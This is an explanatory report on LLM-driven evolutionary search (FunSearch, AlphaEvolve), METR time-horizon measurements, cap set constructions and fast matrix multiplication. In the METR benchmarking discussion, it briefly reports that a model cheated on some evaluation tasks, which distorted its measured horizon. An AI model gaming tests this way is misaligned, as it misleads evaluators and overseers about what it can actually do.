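# Evolutionary search systems for discovery, and whether they replace sustained reasoning

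## Long research tasks, short model calls and automatic evaluators

Evolutionary search systems for discovery use a large language model to write many candidate solutions to a problem. They score each candidate automatically, then build new candidates from those that score best. The best-known examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on several open mathematical problems. Other groups have since built many systems that work the same way.

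In an evolutionary search system, the model does only a small piece of work at a time. A *model call* is one request to a language model and its reply. During a call, the model can use only what it learned in training and its *context*, the text it can see while producing the reply. Nothing from one call carries over to the next unless the later request includes that text again. A run may consist of hundreds or thousands of calls, and each has to produce one program worth scoring. Human researchers usually work differently, and may spend months on one problem, with each week's work building on the week before. If many short calls and an automatic score can do some of that work, parts of research might be automated before any model can reason steadily for months.

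### Long-horizon coherence

*Long-horizon coherence* is the ability of one model or agent to keep pursuing a goal consistently over a long chain of dependent steps. The dependence matters as much as the length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes this distinction on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or parallel model calls could share them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

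Context size determines how much text a model can see at once, but a model may still drift from a project's purpose with the whole record in its context. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026) lists three problems with long contexts. Every call re-reads the whole context, which costs money. The agent also becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning, and it is more likely to lose track of the task. The paper's system therefore ends a session when the context has grown too expensive or the agent has stalled, and starts a fresh agent that can consult a database of past attempts. An agent with a modest context and good records may stay on task longer than one that keeps everything in its context.

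A system can also work coherently through a task without learning anything that lasts to the next one. Language models are often in this position, because an ordinary call leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can make up for this by storing lessons outside the model. In AgentDiscover, an optional second agent reads the transcripts of finished sessions and writes files of advice for later ones.

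### Why long chains are fragile

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody catches any errors, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 0.99 per step, an agent has about a 0.7% chance of completing 500 steps and an even chance of completing 69. To have an even chance of completing 500, it would need a success rate of about 0.9986 per step, or one error in roughly 720 steps.

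This model is simplified because real agents notice and repair some of their errors, which can greatly raise the success rate. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors before they do any harm, the effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Automatic scoring can also catch errors the agent misses, and saving each scored success limits how much work a later error can destroy.

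The assumption that slips are independent is also doubtful. If it held, an agent working near its limit would succeed on some attempts and fail on others at almost every task. But METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure seems to come from particular things the model cannot do, which greater care at each step would not fix.

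### How long a task current models can complete

METR measures progress with a *time horizon*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In its usual form the curve is

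P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the work. It does not give the time for which an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

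*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and found that the horizon had grown exponentially across 12 models released from 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026. METR then added much longer tasks and published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models could finish tasks of a working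 month about seven months later and tasks of a working year after about twenty months. The case for using search as a stopgap until models can sustain long projects may therefore not hold for long.

The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the suite then had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. METR put its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon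 trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. So increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

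The kinds of work the tasks leave out matter more here than the error bars. METR designed its original suite to be self-contained, well specified and automatically scorable, and most research is none of these. The human times also come from people new to the material, who work more slowly than someone who knows the project. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models have still improved on this kind of task. METR placed newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

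An earlier test showed the same weakness. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks.

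Records of work inside AI companies point to shorter horizons. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The success rate was 79% for checks on training runs but only about 25% for complex coding of inference systems, the software that runs finished models. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

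The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task length at which benchmarks suggest models should succeed 80% of the time with the same measure in AI companies' own data. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figure from a general index of model capability, but the direction of the difference fits other evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

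A fair estimate is that the best models can do a week of well-specified, checkable work, and considerably less when the work is neither well-specified nor checkable. Both METR's original tasks and evolutionary search need a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

### The evaluator loop: packing circles in a square

An *evaluator* is a program that scores a candidate without human judgment. An *evaluator loop* repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and uses the scored ones to prompt new proposals. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) illustrates this loop with a problem that many of these systems have attempted: place a fixed number of circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

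The model writes a program that places the circles and outputs a list of their centres and radii. The program may construct an arrangement directly, or it may search through many arrangements and return the best. The evaluator runs the program and checks the list. A circle with centre (*x*, *y*) and radius *r* lies inside the square if *x* and *y* are both between *r* and 1 − *r*. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. With 26 circles there are 325 pairs to test, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. If the list passes, its score is the sum of the radii.

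A first program for 26 circles might lay out 25 of them in a five-by-five grid, each with radius 0.1, and fit the last into a gap between four neighbours with a radius of about 0.041, for a score of 2.541. The *harness*, the code around the model that decides what the model sees and which candidates to keep, stores the program and its score in a *program database*. It then includes the program in the next prompt and asks the model to improve it. Suppose the model replies with a program that starts from the grid, uses a numerical optimiser to shift all the circles at once, and reaches 2.60. The harness adds that program to the database, and later prompts build on it. If another reply produces overlapping circles, the evaluator rejects it, and the search has wasted only one call and one check. One prompt that Gideoni and colleagues reproduce gives 2.635 as the best known sum for 26 circles,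 which provides a clear target.

No model call depends on memory of an earlier one. The database stores the progress, and the score determines which candidates are kept. Because the score is graded, a packing that is better by 0.001 counts as better, so the loop can advance in small steps.

### Terms from evolutionary computation

Most of the vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, an older branch of computer science that borrows ideas from biology. The *population* is the set of candidates the system currently keeps. A *mutation* is a change that turns an existing candidate into a new one. In older systems a mutation was usually a random edit, and random edits usually break a program. A language model can instead make a change that a programmer might plausibly try, such as replacing the fixed grid with an optimiser. *Selection* is choosing which candidates to keep and build on, normally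 favouring those with high scores.

A *local optimum* is a candidate that no small change improves, although better candidates exist further away. The grid of 25 circles with one more in a gap is an example, if a small change means altering one circle. Every circle touches its neighbours or the walls and cannot grow while the others stay where they are. A search that altered single circles and accepted only improvements would never get past 2.541. To reach 2.635, a search has to move many circles together or temporarily accept arrangements that score worse.

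The harness must therefore divide a limited number of calls between *exploitation*, which means refining candidates that already score well, and *exploration*, which means trying different ones that may score worse at first. If it always shows the model the top program, the model will tend to produce variations on that program, and the search may get stuck in a local optimum. Showing programs at random wastes calls on poor starting points. Most systems choose earlier programs for the prompt by a mixture of score and variety.

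Packing circles suits this method unusually well because people chose the problem, defined a valid answer and wrote the checker before the first model call, and the score measures exactly what they wanted. For research in general, does the loop remove the need for long-horizon coherence, or is it still needed for the choices people make around the loop and for discoveries that depend on a long plan? And which research problems lack an evaluator that is fast enough to run thousands of times and faithful enough that a high score means a real solution?

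## How FunSearch evolved short functions into new mathematical constructions

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", showed that an evaluator loop built on a language model could improve the best known answers to open mathematical problems. People write most of a program, and the system evolves one short function inside it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and tests it mainly on the cap set problem, where good answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with packing circles.

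### The cap set problem

A *cap set* is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position. The addition wraps round at 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Geometrically, this means no three of the points lie on a line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of the largest size. Mathematicians know the largest size exactly only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, with far too many combinations for a computer to try them all.

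Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If the largest cap set in *d* dimensions has *c* vectors, the *capacity* is the highest value that *c*^(1/*d*) reaches or approaches over all *d*. The 2^*d* vectors that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, so the capacity is at least 2. Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756. The best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180.

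### One cycle of the search

FunSearch starts from a program with three functions. The first, *evaluate*, scores the finished cap set by counting its vectors. The second, *solve*, is a fixed *skeleton* that builds the set. It calls the third function, *priority*, to give every vector a number. It then repeatedly adds the vector with the highest number, skipping any that would complete a line with two vectors already in the set, until none remain. This algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking option at each step and never undoes a choice.

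The language model rewrites only *priority*, whose first version returns 0 for every vector. The skeleton breaks ties by dictionary order, so it chooses exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, which gives a score of 256 in eight dimensions. Any improvement has to come from a better rule for ordering the vectors.

To build a prompt, the harness takes two earlier versions of *priority* from the program database and sorts them by score. It names the worse one "priority_v0" and the better one "priority_v1", then adds only the opening line of "priority_v2" for the model to complete. Since the two examples run from worse to better, a natural continuation is a version that scores even higher. The harness samples four completions of each prompt and sends them to the evaluators.

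The skeleton never adds a vector that would complete a line, so even a bad priority function produces a valid cap set. A candidate can fail only by crashing, returning something unusable, or exceeding the limits on time and memory, which were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for cap sets. The harness discards candidates that fail and stores the rest for use in later prompts.

### Islands and clusters

The harness divides the database into ten *islands*, subpopulations that evolve separately to preserve variety. For each prompt, it picks an island at random, takes both programs from it, and adds the new programs to the same island. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by their best program and deletes everything on the bottom five. It then restarts each of those with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This replaces islands stuck in local optima without interrupting the search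 on the others.

Within an island, the harness groups together programs that earn the same score on every test input. It first picks one of these clusters and then a program inside it, favouring shorter programs. The probability of picking cluster *i* is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* = *T*₀ (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of cluster *i*, typically its average over the test inputs. The sum runs over every cluster *j* on the island, so the probabilities add up to 1. When the *temperature* *T* is low, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring cluster, and raising it makes weaker clusters more likely to be chosen. *T*₀ is the starting temperature, *n* is the number of programs on the island, and "*n* mod *N*" is the remainder after dividing *n* by *N*. The supplement to the paper gives *T*₀ as 0.1 and *N* as 30,000, so the temperature falls steadily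 from 0.1 towards zero as an island gains 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1 and starts to fall again.

These settings strongly favour the highest-scoring clusters. If the scores are plain cap set sizes, even at the highest temperature a cluster that scores one vector higher than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply the next example. Much of the variety in the search must therefore come from the islands and the randomness of the model's replies.

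### Scale, cost and results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better but slower one. They used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code, which is very weak by the standards of 2026. The results took on the order of a million samples. A typical run used 15 samplers, which call the model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors, all running in parallel. They estimate in the supplement that a two-day experiment with two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines, using the open model StarCoder.

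In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success. If each run cost about as much as the experiment in the supplement, the 140 runs cost between $110,000 and $200,000 in total. Other problems were much easier. All 15 runs aimed at the capacity improved on the earlier bound, though by different amounts.

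The team also tried online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and a program must immediately put each in a bin, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rules generally do this only when the item would almost fill the bin. Otherwise they choose a bin that will have a useful amount of space left. On a benchmark called OR1, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On OR4, which has more items, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. With 100,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a common model of real scheduling jobs, they were 3.79% and 0.03%. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved rules, because FunSearch fitted them to each family of test cases, while best fit is a general rule.

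### The symmetry that researchers noticed

The set of 512 vectors does not improve the lower bound on the capacity, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.181. To raise the bound, the team used a construction that Yves Edel published in 2004, which relies on a collection of vectors called an *admissible set*. Each entry in a vector (0, 1 or 2) selects one of three small cap sets, and joining the selected sets gives one piece of a cap set in many more dimensions. Conditions on the admissible set prevent points in different pieces from lining up. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that a bound that holds in arbitrarily high dimensions then depends on finding a single finite object. The evaluator needed this earlier theory to have an object to score.

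Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had reached a lower bound of 2.2180 by searching for admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. FunSearch first raised the bound to 2.2184 by finding a complete admissible set whose vectors each have 12 entries, 7 of them non-zero.

The researchers then read the winning function. It used an entry's position only through its remainder after division by 4, which puts positions 0, 4 and 8 in one group, positions 1, 5 and 9 in another, and so on. To see the pattern better, they ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for every high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. The new function was longer, but its regularities were clearer. They found that the admissible set stayed the same when they rotated the entries within any of the four groups of three. Three of the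 five runs found a complete set, and all three sets had this symmetry, although fewer than 1% of complete sets of this kind do.

The team guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for longer vectors too, and confirmed this in small cases. They then rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets, choosing each group of three entries from a list of seven patterns. This greatly reduced the *search space*, the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows. There are about 282 billion vectors with 24 entries, but only 5.8 million ways to choose eight patterns. The restricted search found a complete set with 15 entries per vector, which gave a bound of about 2.2195. It then found a partial set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries, which gave 2.2202.

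FunSearch achieved 0.0004 of the total 0.0022 improvement before the researchers noticed the symmetry and 0.0018 afterwards. Each model call wrote only one short function. The researchers decided which program was worth studying, formed a hypothesis from it, tested it and redesigned the search around it. These steps depended on one another and on remembering the project's purpose, so people provided the long-horizon coherence.

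### Why search for programs

The same loop could have asked the model to list the vectors directly, but the largest admissible set has more than 200,000 of them, while the function that generates it is a few lines long. Changing one condition in the function can also reorder thousands of vectors at once. A search that swapped single vectors would easily get stuck, because improving the set can require changing many of them together.

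The supplement compares FunSearch with a SAT solver, which works on the vectors themselves. For each problem, the team ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours. Without extra help, the solver completed an admissible set with 9 entries per vector but failed at 10, while FunSearch reached 12. With constraints Tyrrell designed by hand, the solver reached 11, and with the symmetry, FunSearch reached 15. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) quotes an email from FunSearch co-author Alhussein Fawzi, who said that an earlier attempt at DeepMind to find constructions directly with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, also failed to scale to large problems.

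Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute much of this success to a preference for objects with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Davis objects that a short program can find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. That program would take impractically long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time. The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out a narrower explanation. FunSearch looks for short programs that also finish within seconds or minutes, and many good constructions are regular enough for such a program to produce them.

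The language model also contributes to the search. When the team replaced it with random edits, the search was still about 240 vectors short of the complete set of 3,003 vectors, each with 15 entries, after more than 50 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run on the same problem started 1,161 vectors short and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. It was 75 short after 88,548 calls and finished after 1,732,100, so the last 75 vectors took about 95% of the calls.

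### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues give three conditions under which FunSearch works best:

1. An efficient evaluator exists.
2. The score is rich enough to measure small improvements, which rules out a simple pass or fail.
3. People can supply a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve.

Proving theorems falls outside the method because it is unclear how to score a partial proof.

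Davis agrees with the list but suspects that "works best" should read "works at all". Davis adds that a good solution must be reachable through the chosen skeleton, which people can rarely know in advance. In the cap set problem, there was no guarantee that a greedy algorithm with fixed priorities could produce a record result.

The supplement tests the third condition by removing parts of the system and running each version five times on the set with 15 entries per vector. The full system completed the set in two runs, and a version that showed the model only one earlier program completed it in one. Versions without the skeleton, without evolution or with a single island never completed it. Five runs are too few to rank the versions by number of successes. The average sizes are more informative, and they fell most without the skeleton or without evolution.

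### Davis's criticism and what followed

On the day the paper appeared, Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) predicted in *FunSearch* that using language models to tailor algorithms would become common practice for many problems in science and industry. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in January 2024 that there was "essentially zero reason" to expect help with society's pressing scientific and engineering problems. He judged FunSearch "one of the most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics, and saw no clear case that its results were much more important than those of earlier systems.

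Davis also argued that the model's part in the work was remarkably shallow. He said it was never told what problem it was working on, and only produced variations on two functions, millions of times. In his view, even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no chance to use that ability. The first claim is slightly overstated, because the published template for *priority* includes a one-line description that mentions the cap set. But the model was given neither the skeleton nor the evaluator, and the team's finding that the exact choice of model mattered little supports Davis's point. Davis thought the most interesting part of the project was the discovery of the symmetry, and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it.

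The forecast that the technique would remain niche was wrong. In December 2024, DeepMind reported that a version of FunSearch, working on code outlines written by people, had beaten top competitors' solutions in programming contests that reward the best approximate answer. In June 2026, Omar Fawzi, another of the system's co-authors, described the approach as very widely applied in his slides *FunSearch* (2026), and credited AlphaEvolve with helping to advance hundreds of mathematical problems. Davis's description of the limits has proved more accurate. The wider use still depends on fast evaluators that measure degrees of success, and Fawzi lists a fast evaluation with a "signal of performance" among the features that made the cap set problem suitable.

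### Later cap set records

FunSearch's record of 512 vectors in eight dimensions still stands, and mathematicians have since explained where it comes from. FunSearch's team had noticed that the set resembles the Hill cap, the largest cap set in six dimensions, which Raymond Hill described in 1973. *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) gives a general rule for building one from the other. The rule takes a cap set that stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign, and replaces those two coordinates with four. If the original has *s* vectors, and *c* of them have zeros in both coordinates, the new set has 4(*s* + *c*) vectors. The Hill cap has 112 vectors, 16 of them with both zeros, so the new set has 4(112 + 16) = 512. It is the same as FunSearch's set, apart from a change of coordinates.

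The same rule, applied to a known set of 236 vectors in seven dimensions, gives 1,104 vectors in nine dimensions, where the record had been 1,082. Holden also used a different construction to raise the record in eleven dimensions from 5,504 to 5,744. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, helped with the exploration, the code and the manuscript.

The capacity bound has risen further, and most of the increase came from new constructions. Tyrrell calculated in 2022 that admissible sets could not raise the bound above about 2.233 with the six-dimensional cap sets then in use, and did not expect more computer searches for admissible sets to raise it significantly. Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, used a later evolutionary system to find a set of 1,270,863 vectors with 27 entries each, which raised the bound by only 0.0001. Eric Naslund announced a larger improvement in September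 2026. Two months later, Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of 2.2292.

| Lower bound | Who and when | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 | Construction based on admissible sets |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 | Larger admissible sets from a SAT solver |
| 2.2184 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023 | First function evolved by FunSearch |
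| 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2023 | Search restricted to symmetric sets |
| 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues, 2025 | Evolutionary search with longer vectors |
| 2.22175 | Naslund, September 2026 | Explicit construction |
| 2.2292 | Lu, November 2026 | Recursive construction with a new kind of building block |

Earlier constructions required every small building block to be a cap set itself. Lu's seven-dimensional blocks may contain lines, but a system of labels ensures that the finished set has none. One ingredient is FunSearch's set of 512 vectors. Lu deletes a coordinate from them, keeps the 160 points where two vectors now coincide, and builds both types of block from those points. Other mathematicians have now used the 512-vector set, which partly answers Davis's doubts about the mathematics. But the bound rose about four times as much between *X-evolve* and Lu's proof as it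 had through FunSearch, and the larger gain came from changing the construction that earlier searches had kept fixed.

Something similar happened on a related problem about sets without evenly spaced triples. *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds* (Elsholtz and Roth, 2026) reports that the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on the two-dimensional case and found many sets with an area of about 7/24, or 0.2917, but none larger. Elsholtz and Roth then constructed one with an area of 0.2943 by removing points in a different order.

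## How AlphaEvolve evolved whole programs and search methods

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, kept FunSearch's loop of short model calls and automatic scores but let the model rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) used it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, to work on more than 50 other mathematical problems, and to speed up parts of Google's computing infrastructure.

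A user supplies AlphaEvolve with a starting program and an evaluator, which can return several scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the model may change, and the rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton.

### One cycle of the search

At the start of each cycle, the harness samples the program database for a *parent*, which the model will edit, and several *inspirations*, other programs that show the model different approaches. The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual program can survive even if more conventional ones outscore it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features.

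The harness then builds a prompt from the parent, the inspirations, their scores and instructions for proposing changes. The user can add background, such as equations, code or whole papers. To vary the prompts, the harness can fill parts of a template with random choices from alternatives the user has written. It can also have the model write its own instructions, called *meta prompts*, which the harness evolves in a separate database.

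The model normally replies with edits, each quoting a passage of the parent's code and giving a replacement. In one illustration, the parent is an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy, and the prompt also shows an earlier program that reached 79.6%. The model's reply includes a comment that the network is too small, and its edits add three blocks of layers and switch to an optimiser that discourages large weights. The harness applies the edits and sends the new program to the evaluators.

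Because evaluation can take a lot of computing time, the user can divide it into stages of increasing difficulty. A program that fails the small or easy tests never reaches the more demanding ones. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. The harness then stores the program with its scores for later cycles. Many cycles run at once, so a slow evaluation does not delay the others.

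The 2025 AlphaEvolve system used two models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but stronger, occasionally contributed better ones.

### What changed from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
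| Evaluation of a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of stronger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluators because it needs fewer samples. Novikov and colleagues estimate that it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate each candidate. At that rate, 5,000 candidates would take half a million hours, while the 1.7 million calls that FunSearch needed for one of its cap set problems would take about 170 million.

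Because AlphaEvolve uses fewer samples than FunSearch, each one also has to be better. FunSearch's model only had to continue a pattern of short functions, while AlphaEvolve's has to read a long program, work out from the scores what helped, and make changes in several places that fit together. AlphaEvolve therefore relies more on what the model does in each call and less on selection among huge numbers of guesses.

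Scoring programs on several measures often helped even when the user cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

### Evolving programs that search

For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the answer rather than programs that construct it directly. It did this because a model call is slow and expensive, while checking a packing or a graph often takes a fraction of a second. If each call produced only one construction, the evaluators would be idle most of the time, whereas a search method can try millions of constructions before the next call.

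Each evolved program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. The search at first favours programs that make large gains from a random or simple arrangement, but as the construction improves, it shifts to programs that make fine adjustments to a nearly optimal one.

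A record may therefore come from a series of specialised programs, each starting where another stopped. The disadvantage is that mathematicians may learn little from the final program about how the search reached its result, although they can still study the construction itself.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the failed experiment that led to this method. On their first problem, they asked the model to write a mathematical function directly. To get more out of each call to the model, they had the evaluator test thousands of simple variations on every function. This limited the search to variations they had chosen, and the results were poor. They removed this limit by letting the model write the search method itself.

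Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetric objects, which short programs can describe, and that evolved search methods work better for irregular ones.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The ordinary method for *n*×*n* matrices uses *n*³ multiplications, which is 8 for 2×2 and 64 for 4×4. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that 7 are enough for 2×2 matrices. His method adds entries before multiplying, so one multiplication contributes to several entries of the answer.

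Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out Strassen's seven products. If *a* and *b* stand for the entries of the two matrices, two of the products are

ρ₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and ρ₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂

The unwanted term *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancels in their sum, leaving *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. The product ρ₁ also contributes to the bottom right entry.

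Saving multiplications matters more than saving additions because the entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, and multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them. An algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with *R* multiplications can also multiply large *n*×*n* matrices by dividing each into a 4×4 grid of blocks and multiplying the blocks the same way. The total work then grows in proportion to *n* raised to the power log₄ *R*. This power is 3 for the ordinary method, about 2.807 for Strassen's method applied twice (7 × 7 = 49 multiplications), and about 2.792 for an algorithm with 48 multiplications.

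#### Why the number of terms counts multiplications

A *tensor* here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. The table for 4×4 matrix multiplication has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions, one for each combination of an entry in the first matrix, an entry in the second and an entry in the answer. A position holds 1 if the product of the two input entries is a term in the sum for that entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. The 64 ones correspond to the 64 multiplications of the ordinary method.

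The simplest kind of tensor, a *rank-one* tensor, comes from three lists of numbers *u*, *v* and *w*. The number at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) is *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ. A *tensor decomposition* writes the whole table *T* as a sum of rank-one tensors:

*T* = *u*₁⊗*v*₁⊗*w*₁ + *u*₂⊗*v*₂⊗*w*₂ + … + *u*_R⊗*v*_R⊗*w*_R

Each term describes one multiplication. The list *u* gives the weights for a sum of entries from the first matrix, and *v* does the same for the second. The algorithm multiplies these two sums, and *w* determines how much of the product to add to each entry of the answer. For Strassen's ρ₁, reading each 2×2 matrix row by row, the lists are *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 1, 0, −1) and *w* = (0, 1, 0, 1). The number of terms, *R*, is therefore the number of multiplications. The smallest possible *R* is the *rank* of the tensor, though researchers often call the *R* of a particular decomposition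 its rank too. Nobody knows the smallest possible *R* even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known algorithm uses 23 multiplications.

#### How the search reached 48

A decomposition with 48 terms has 48 numbers in each term, or 2,304 in total, and these must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each position in the table. A common way to search for a decomposition is to start from random numbers and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve a program that did this. The starting program had a simple rule for choosing the initial numbers, a measure of the error, and the standard optimiser Adam.

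The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes, from many random starting points. It recorded the lowest number of terms the program reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction mattered because the number of terms can stay at 49 through many useful changes. A program that reaches 49 more often is probably a better search method, and the evaluator could reward the program before it found anything new. The evaluator also rounded every number in the decomposition to the nearest whole or half number so that the result was exact.

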